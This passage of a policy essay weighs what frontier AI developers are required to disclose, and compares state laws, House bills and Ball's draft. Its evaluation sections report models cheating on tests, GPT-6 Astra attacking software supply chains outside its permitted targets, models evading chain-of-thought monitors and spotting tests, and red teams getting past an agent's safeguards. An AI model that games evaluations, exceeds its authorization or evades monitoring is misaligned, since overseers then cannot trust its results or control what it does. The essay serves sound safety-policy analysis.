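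Neither of the Andreessen Horowitz proposals covers this, because both leave out downstream companies. Perault's reason for leaving them out is a good reason not to ask a startup when another company's training data ends, but it doesn't apply to the name of the base model. The startup chose that model, so it has the first-hand knowledge that Perault's own test requires.

A startup might object that naming its supplier would help competitors copy its product. A law could address that concern by letting the company give the name to a regulator in confidence, but its customers would then depend on the regulator to pass on warnings. Even if a buyer knows which base model a product uses, reassuring results for that model may not hold for the product, because further training can weaken the model's safeguards.

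A brand name may cover more than one model, even when one company makes them all. When safeguards intervened in Anthropic's benchmark runs for Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 completed most of the affected cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed most of the affected biology tasks. Fable's training data end in June 2026, but Opus 4.8's end in January. If the same substitution happened for a customer, a security question sent to Fable could be answered by a model with no training data on flaws published in the five months between. Anthropic discloses this arrangement, but answering the five questions would not require it to.

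A restricted model can also reach people through a product. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but the model also powers Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and is available to every customer on the company's Enterprise plan. That may be quite safe, since the tool does one defensive job and a person reviews the fixes it suggests. An assessor who read "verified organizations only" would still underestimate how many companies benefit from the model's abilities. Assessors know to check the product only because Anthropic disclosed which model it uses.

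### How much a mandate would add

A law requiring the five answers would produce almost no new information from Anthropic. The company already publishes its name, the release date, the training dates, the inputs and outputs, a short statement of purpose and its terms. Its weakest answer is on languages, where it gives a general description and a table of test scores instead of a list of supported languages. Cloud companies repeat some of these facts for their own customers. For example, AWS's technical guide *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the June cutoff and marks audio, speech and video as unsupported, which is clearer than leaving them out.

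Perault suggests that much of the industry is similar. He writes that many developers already say which languages their models support, and that reporting scores on standard benchmarks is normal practice. He says open-source developers often say more than closed developers about a model's attributes and how others might use it. Makers of open-weight models also have a practical reason to publish a licence, because businesses need to know what they may do with the files. Perault doesn't count which companies publish which facts, and his firm has an interest in a light mandate. But his description implies that his own proposal would produce less new information, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate how much developers already disclose.

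A mandate could still improve how developers present the facts. Anthropic spreads them across product pages, a system card, a help article, a usage policy and separate terms for individuals and businesses. A standard form, such as the one the EU uses for documentation, would put them in one place and make companies easier to compare. It would also specify which training date developers should give.

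The law could also require developers to keep the facts available for as long as people use the model. By late 2026 Anthropic's table of language scores covered Fable 5.2 and no longer included its predecessor, Fable 5.1, although Anthropic still listed Fable 5.1 as an active older model that it wouldn't retire before September 2027. Access rules also change. The Fable 5.1 product page at first described Mythos 5.1 as open only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program, but by October the company was directing applicants to its verification programs. Perault's duty to correct material changes would cover a change like that, and a dated record of old versions would help investigators more than a page that shows only the latest information.

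The law would add the most information where a developer publishes little or nothing, or sells a product without naming the model inside it. Andreessen Horowitz's exemptions could leave out many of those companies. The largest developers would have to comply, but they are the most likely to have published this information already.

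## What a risk assessment needs to know about a model

A risk assessment estimates how likely a model is to cause a particular serious harm and judges whether the developer has done enough to prevent it. The assessor first specifies the harm and the test result that would call for action, then examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The assessor next considers the model's own misbehaviour, the security of its weights, its use inside the company, the decision to release it, and events after release. Identity disclosures help the assessor find the right company and version. Most of the other information has to come from the developer or from testers to whom it has given access.

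### The harm and the threshold

A reader can't use a test score to judge safety without knowing which harm it relates to. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make the largest developers cover five kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive hacking; automated AI research; harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations; and loss of control over a model. For each, they would have to publish how they test for the risk and the threshold at which they must respond, stated as a model behaviour or a test result.

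Outsiders can tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold only if the developer defines the threshold as a measurable result. For example, a developer could promise to act when novices using the model complete a set laboratory task twice as often as novices without it, rather than when the model creates "unacceptable" biological risk. When the developer set the threshold also matters, because one that has already seen the test results can put the threshold just above them.

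The developer should list the harms it considered. For each one, it should state what test result would make it act and when it chose that criterion. Omissions from the list are also useful, because a researcher who sees that a developer tested for hacking but not for manipulation knows to test for manipulation next.

### What the model can do

One common measure of ability is the 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines it as the time a human would need for tasks at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, and notes that it doesn't measure how long the agent can keep running. In June, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The estimate depended on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden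 strategy.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring whether the model can do the work as set, but it may underrate a model that took a shortcut when it could have done the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with tasks it did not complete as set. Discarding the runs left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

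A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could truthfully publish the lowest time horizon figure, and one that wanted to impress investors could truthfully publish the highest, which is about 24 times larger. A figure of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but a reader who had only the time horizon couldn't have reached that conclusion, because METR relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

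Models cheat on more than one set of tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five models it checked on hacking exercises. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

A model can also score low because testers did too little elicitation, which is the effort to draw out the most a model can do through tools, prompting, extra training or computing time. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured ability, and even how fast the best models appear to be improving. In one of the institute's simulated network attacks, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, as The Decoder reports. The results differ by a single attempt, so reporting them as 20 and 30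 percent could suggest a ranking that the test doesn't support. Success rates were also still rising with more computing, so neither result shows the most the model can do.

A perfect score needs as much explanation as a low one. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building it and had expected no model released in 2026 to crack it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the standard Windows defences. The network had automated protection but no team of defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

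Those conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-defended company. Other conditions made it harder, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have helped the models. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Readers could not reach either judgement from the "100%" figure alone.

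### The biology trial

Written tests can overstate how much a model helps a person in practice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners in the laboratory.

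In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

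These figures are weak evidence that AI gives beginners no help. So few people succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a model to the pooled data and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is useful to a risk assessor because it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

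The trial can't settle the question for later models. Some participants also didn't make full use of the models they had, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer that quoted "5.2 against 6.6 percent" in support of a model released in late 2026 would mislead its readers, even though the quotation was accurate.

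### STREAM and the contents of a usable test report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer the most detailed checklist for reporting such tests. They drew it up in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to, and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out;
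- how the testers built and scored the test;
- the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation;
- the results, with their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- the performance of human experts, or another point of comparison;
- the conclusions, including what evidence would overturn them.

STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. It excludes trials with human participants, such as Hong's, and red teams' attempts to break safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues expect that STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to hacking and other fields. STREAM scores measure the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could get full marks for a poor test if it reported the test honestly.

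Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report gave an example question or full details of elicitation, or stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong. The reports predate STREAM, and developers' reporting may have improved since.

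Two of the cases show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, but it had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers used their recommended format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

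A national standard that required all 28 criteria for every test would be long, and much of the detail would serve only specialists in test design. A usable report can be shorter if it includes:

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active;
- the ability that the test measures, with one sample question if the test is private;
- the tools, prompting and computing budget that the testers gave the model;
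- the number of questions and runs, with a range of uncertainty;
- the scoring rule, including the number of cheating attempts and how the testers counted them;
- a comparison with people, and a description of who they were;
- the name of the tester, and any right the developer had to block publication.

A specialist can judge a benchmark's difficulty and relevance from a sample question. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, recommends publishing one per benchmark in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. When a developer can't safely publish a detail, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that it show the detail to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and print that body's statement in its report.

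The last item on the list comes from METR's experience with Sol. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, as an investor who read only "independently tested by METR" might have done.

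Poor reporting extends well beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal for a common format, covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and finds systematic gaps in how people report them.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards on, with them off, or both ways. McCaslin and colleagues, drawing on work by Bowen and co-authors, object to reports that give results only with safeguards on, because those results make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

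An assessor who has test results both with and without a model's safeguards can work out what to check next. If the model fails at a dangerous chemistry task even with its safeguards off, the assessor can worry less about the safeguards, at least until the developer improves the model. If it succeeds, the risk depends on how well the safeguards work, and the assessor should ask who has tried to break them. Publishing only the result with safeguards off would mislead readers, because most customers can't use that version.

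Testing the safeguards also takes effort. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for security faults in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two faults and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team found a way past the product's protections that worked about half the time. If the team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported that the protections held.

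A developer that says its safeguards resisted attack should also disclose who attacked them, how long the attackers spent, what access they had, how many serious breaches they found, and whether the developer fixed them. It should also give the date of the test. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems, so a good result from the previous autumn would have been worth rechecking. None of these facts would reveal how to carry out an attack.

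### Deception and acting beyond instructions

A model can also do harm that no user asked for, by deceiving people or exceeding its instructions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes AISI's tests of one such behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, and two of its predecessors. Each model worked on a difficult hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. The researchers counted how often a model attempted a supply-chain attack on outsiders by trying to get malicious code into software that other people rely on.

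GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block this activity. The 29.2 percent figure therefore reflects the model's own tendencies, and the filters would probably have stopped much of this behaviour in the product OpenAI sells.

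A reader could misjudge the 29 percent figure in either direction. The researchers wrote scenarios that were likely to bring the behaviour out, so Astra would attack outsiders less often in ordinary jobs. But some runs reached their limit before Astra had finished, and a longer test might have produced a higher rate. Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave that as its reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the behaviour, but they also saw Astra attack targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

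The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had drawn the most violations in early testing, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence telling the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it completed an attack in 4 of 49. A business deploying the model would want to know that a clear instruction greatly reduces attacks but doesn't always prevent them.

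OpenAI's own testing ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order to AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation in which OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. Both rankings could be correct. Judging by the flagged cases, OpenAI's simulation included everyday software work, whereas AISI concentrated on hacking exercises that had got stuck. Astra may behave better than Sol most of the time and worse under that kind of pressure. A reader who saw only one result would be misled about which model is safer.

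A low rate of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the developer would have noticed misbehaviour when it occurred. Developers look for misbehaviour partly in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. METR found the faults it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported them. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

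A report on misbehaviour should give the number of violations and runs, the kind of situation, which safeguards were on, and any signs that the model recognized the test. It should also state how often the developer's monitors catch a model that is trying to evade them.

### Stolen weights and use inside the company

Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so an assessor worried about theft should look at the results of tests run with safeguards off. The assessor also needs to know how hard the weights are to steal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. An insurer can't set a premium from a list of measures like that, and a more detailed list might help a thief.

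It would be more useful for the developer to state the most capable attacker it believes it can keep out, such as a lone criminal, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service, and whether anyone outside the company has checked this claim. The developer might still be wrong, and few outsiders could find out. This is the weakest item in the assessment because there is so little public evidence on how accurate such claims are.

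Internal deployment means a developer's own use of a model, before or without public release. Many disclosure rules apply only when a model goes on sale, which can be months after staff start using it. ARI points to evidence that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before the public has access to them, and its blueprint counts internal use as deployment. In July, for example, agents from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

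Outside testers can't easily learn what happens inside a developer. METR learned of incidents inside OpenAI because the company chose to share them. It also writes that traditional pre-release testing can't establish whether models are just getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. At a minimum, a developer could disclose whether it is using a model more capable than any it has released, which systems that model can change without a person's approval, and how the company monitors it. ARI would go much further and ask for confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated the developer's research, with important changes reported within four business days.

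### The decision to release

Once the test results are in, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The explanation for that decision can be short and still let a critic see which premise to challenge. For example, METR's report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, starts from METR's previous finding that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create severe risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of control. METR found nothing in the new model's design, training incentives or access to tools that changed that conclusion, and it estimated a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes.

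OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to assess. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and reporting its work accurately to users, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Her remarks don't specify where OpenAI set the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, cleared it easily, barely or not at all.

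The developer should publish its release decision, the results it relied on, the main risk it accepted, and the name of the person who approved the release. ARI would already require each company to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. With a name, a regulator knows whom to question. Being named may also make the executive examine the evidence more carefully, as chief executives did when they had to sign their factories' pollution reports.

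### Changes and incidents after release

Assessments go out of date. The AISI results in GPT-6 Astra's original system card came from an early version of the supply-chain test, in which the model too often recognized that it was in a simulation. AISI made the simulation more realistic and published new figures after the release. In December, Zero Energy reported that the same model had solved the network in every run it completed. Engadget reports that the National Cyber Security Centre now advises organizations to consider any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier outdated.

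A developer can't repeat every test each week, but it knows when it has changed something that could alter an earlier result, such as the model's weights, its safeguards or the tools it can use. If the developer published a dated note of each change and stated whether it had repeated the affected tests, businesses using the model could decide whether their own precautions still make sense.

Incident reports should be prompt for the same reason, and they need context as much as test scores do. When agents took harmful action on the live internet during one of AISI's own evaluations, AISI disclosed that this happened in 10 of 122 runs and named the models responsible.

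### Whether risk disclosures are speculation

Opponents of compulsory risk disclosure argue that it would force companies to speculate. They say nobody knows how likely a given model is to contribute to a catastrophe, so a company that must publish an estimate will either guess or hire lawyers to write something vague.

Past forecasts lend this some support. Subject experts and experienced forecasters surveyed before the biology trial predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would succeed. Both groups did far worse, and the predicted gap between them didn't appear. AISI made the opposite mistake when it expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved all year. If specialists can be this wrong about narrow questions a few months ahead, a compulsory estimate of the chance of disaster would be of little use.

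However, almost everything in the steps above is a fact rather than a forecast. It is a fact, for example, that testers ran a model 12 times with its safeguards off, that it succeeded every time, and that a named executive approved its release on a certain day. A threshold is also a fact about the company's plans. ARI builds its proposal on this distinction, basing its standards on capabilities and conduct, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities."

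The reply doesn't cover judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether a laboratory task resembles a real attack. A law can require a company to disclose its judgements and the evidence it used without requiring it to predict anything new. Facts can also mislead, as the three time horizons for Sol show, so a standard that requires results must also require the methods used to produce them.

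### A short candidate list

The removal rule, which strikes out any field the intended readers could do without, leaves eight items from the steps above. Andreessen Horowitz would leave all eight voluntary. The last column marks those that face a further objection.

| Risk disclosure | Decision that depends on it | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Harms considered, and the dated threshold for action on each | Whether a regulator should step in | No further objection |
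| Capability results with safeguards off, with the methods listed above | Whether a researcher should believe the developer's claim | Partly: some details could help attackers |
| Results with safeguards on, and how they performed under attack | Whether a business should add its own protections | Partly: the same concern |
| Rate of deception and of acting beyond instructions, with the situations tested | Whether a business should let the model work unsupervised | Yes: test methods are young, and models may recognize a test |
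| The strongest attacker the weights should withstand, and any outside check | What an insurer should charge | Yes: hard to verify, and detail could help thieves |
| Internal use of a more capable model, with its permissions and monitoring | Whether a regulator should investigate before release | Yes: it could expose unreleased products |
| The release decision, the main accepted risk, the reasons and the approver | Whether staff should release or delay, and whom a regulator should question | Partly: the reasons include judgement |
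| Material changes and serious incidents | Whether anyone should revisit an earlier decision | No, though people disagree on what counts as serious |

A minimal standard can leave out several items that specialists ask for. STREAM includes predictions of how models will perform in the near future, but a regulator would do better to wait for the next model's results. It asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release, but the answer wouldn't change what an insurer or a business does. It also asks developers to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. A regulator would like to know that a senior tester had objected, but a duty to publish objections could discourage staff from writing them down, and whistleblower protection might reveal them more reliably. Publishing a full set of test questions would be dangerous in some fields and would let developers train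 models on the answers. After Astra scored 100 percent on a public hacking benchmark, OpenAI built a newer test of its own because the model might have seen the old material.

The list does not require developers to run any tests, but a company that had never checked its model for biological risk would have to disclose that. An insurer could raise its price in response, and a regulator would know where to start asking questions.

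## Wording the risk disclosures and deciding who is covered

To require the eight risk disclosures, a drafter has to write them as duties that a company can follow and a court can enforce, then decide which companies are covered. Much of the language already exists in laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, two U.S. House bills from 2026, and a draft statute published by the policy writer Dean Ball. The six texts differ most over whether the legislature, a regulator or the developer decides what a risk disclosure contains.

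### The template that three states share

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three state laws as versions of one template. California enacted the first version, SB 53, and its text is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

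Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, or at the same time. The report must give:

- the developer's website, and a way for people to contact the company;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- its output types;
- its intended uses;
- any generally applicable restrictions on use.

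The list is close to Andreessen Horowitz's five questions, but it omits two facts that help testers: the end date of the training data and the types of input the model accepts.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card containing all of this satisfies the law. Large developers must also publish the framework, follow it, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, release decisions and risks from internal use. A large developer must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or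 on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

New York's law has almost the same text as California's. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that replaced much of the original with California's wording, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amended version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten matters, which could matter to a company with a vague framework. A developer needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Large developers must also file a statement of their business names, offices, contacts and owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more.

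Illinois followed in July 2026. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, has the same lists and a similar ownership filing, and it requires machine-readable risk summaries. Researchers could collect these by computer, but Illinois sets no common fields, so two companies' files might be hard to compare. The law takes effect in January 2027, and some duties, including yearly audits, start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

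### How much the states leave to the developer

The three legislatures wrote the identity list but left most of the risk content to each company. A developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, and decides how much of the result to put in a summary. Suppose the biology section of a report consisted of one sentence: "We assessed the model under our framework, with help from one outside evaluator, and it did not reach our threshold." A researcher couldn't tell from that sentence whether the safeguards were on, how many runs the testers did, or how hard they tried to bring out dangerous abilities. The statutes set no minimum level of detail, though a court might demand more.

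All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that published only the lowest of several conflicting figures would be taking a legal risk. The ban is less useful against true statements that tell the reader very little.

Test methods change quickly, which is a good reason to let developers choose their tests. A statute that named the best biology benchmark of 2025 would already look dated. But California's legislators justified the law partly by finding that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and letting each company decide what its summary contains does little to make reporting consistent.

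The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the summaries cover. Under the state laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
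- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this wording, a model that attacks a power grid by itself counts, but one that only advises a human hacker probably doesn't. A developer could leave the risk of such advice out of its summary and still comply. The wording also leaves out foreign influence operations, though Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the largest developers to test for them.

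### What the FRONTIER Act changes

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows most of the template. Its text dated 22 July, the day before the bill's introduction, adds cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available", so the definition could cover a model that helps a human hacker build such a weapon.

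The bill would also reduce developers' freedom to write their own frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company couldn't comply with the law just by writing a vague one and following it. How much this helps would depend on the Under Secretary, since the bill sets the topics but leaves the details to regulation.

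The FRONTIER Act's transparency report has a drafting problem. State laws require only large developers to report on risk, whereas the Act puts the identity list and the risk items in a single list for every frontier developer. But it defines the assessments a company must report as those it conducted under "the frontier AI framework at issue", and only large developers have to write a framework. A smaller company without one could argue that it had no assessments to report. The sponsors probably intended otherwise, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists risk assessments among the things all frontier developers must publish. A drafter could close the gap by requiring every frontier developer to report any assessment of catastrophic risk it has made, or to state that it has made none.

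### Two other designs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would have the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, write the requirements. The agency would have to require disclosure of supported languages, the release date and the knowledge cutoff, as well as foreseen risks, computing power and scores on public or industry-standard benchmarks. Developers would also explain a model's precautions on twelve subjects, including nuclear weapons, medical questions and hiring.

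Because the commission would set one list for everybody, readers could compare companies more easily than under the state laws. But the commission would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later, so developers might publish nothing for about 15 months after enactment. Relying on public benchmarks is also a weakness, because the questions may have been in a model's training data. And the list isn't minimal for the decisions about severe risk discussed earlier, which don't depend on how a model handles hiring, although that information might be necessary for a law against discrimination.

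Dean Ball wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) after working in the Trump administration. It would require two kinds of document from different sets of companies. The first is a model specification, which states how the developer intends a model to behave, the rules it must never break, how it resolves conflicting instructions, and what protections it has for children. The second is a safety framework, for which Ball's requirements are the most detailed of the six texts. A developer would have to state what it will do when a model reaches each threshold, when it will stop training or deployment, what its tests can't show, how far outsiders could reproduce the results, and which executive is accountable.

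However, Ball would not require a report on each model. A reader could learn how a developer planned to test for hacking ability without learning the results. The only test evidence that Ball specifically requires developers to publish concerns minors. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the essay that introduces the draft, he argues that detailed government rules would probably cause more problems than they solve, so developers should manage the risks themselves and tell the public how. That argument supports letting developers choose their tests, but it gives no reason to omit the results from their public disclosures.

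The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a model's identity and its risks in separate documents. The Model Documentation Form records the model's identity and technical design, while the safety and security chapter has the developers of the most powerful models report on severe risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires disclosure directly to regulators, whereas California's reports are public. An American drafter who copied the European form for public use would have to allow for that difference, because members of the public, unlike regulators, usually can't send back a vague answer.

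California also has a separate training-data law, AB 2013. According to the summary that opens the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI that they have offered to Californians since 2022. Knowing where data came from is little help in assessing severe risks.

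### The six texts compared

The table groups the three state laws because their fields are nearly identical. "Large" means that only large frontier developers must make the disclosure. Some items go to a government office instead of the public.

| Field | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | H.R. 8094 | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before commercial release and during the model's life, under agency rules | First documents within 180 days of enactment |
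| Who sets the risk content | Developer, within ten topics | Developer, within federal minimums | Federal Trade Commission | Developer, within a detailed list |
| **Identity disclosures** | | | | |
| Maker | Website and contact; owners too in New York and Illinois (large) | Contact; names and owners (large) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Release date | Yes | Yes | Yes, with version | No |
| End of training data | No | No | Yes | No |
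| Languages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input and output types | Output only | Output only | No | No |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the specification |
| Licence or terms | General restrictions | General restrictions | No | No |
| **Risk disclosures** | | | | |
| Harms and thresholds | In the framework (large) | In the framework (large) | Foreseen risks, without thresholds | In the framework |
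| Capability results | Summaries (large) | Yes, for assessments under a framework | Benchmark scores | Only tests concerning minors |
| Safeguards | In the framework (large) | In the framework (large) | Precautions on twelve subjects | In the framework, with how the developer judges them |
| Deception and acting beyond instructions | Only some incidents | Only some incidents | No | Intended behaviour only |
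| Security of weights | Practices (large) | Practices (large) | No | Practices |
| Internal use | Framework and regular summaries (large) | Framework and regular summaries (large) | No | In the framework |
| Release decision | Process only (large) | Process only (large) | No | Process, criteria and accountable executive |
| Changes to the model | New report if substantial | New report if substantial | Overview of past edits | Framework explains when to test again |
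| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the Commerce Department | Monitoring procedures | Response procedures |
| **Other fields** | | | | |
| Training data and computing | No; AB 2013 covers data in California | No | Yes | No |

Compliance with the identity rows is easy to check because most are yes or no, while the risk rows largely concern processes and frameworks. None of the six texts expressly requires a developer to publish test results with safeguards off, how often a model exceeded its instructions in tests, the strongest attacker its model weights should be protected against, or its reasons for releasing a particular model. A company could therefore leave all four out of its summary, though some already publish part of this information.

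A legislature can fix the questions without choosing the tests. In place of "summaries" of assessments, it could require this:

> For each listed harm, the developer shall state the most demanding test it ran, the model version tested, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and the result. If the developer ran no test for a harm, it shall state that.

This wording names no benchmark, so legislators wouldn't have to amend it whenever testers invent a better one. A developer could still pick an easy test, but researchers could see that it had. The disadvantage is that developers have more chances to make a mistake when they must disclose more facts, which matters most where the penalty is heavy.

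### Computing thresholds and money tests

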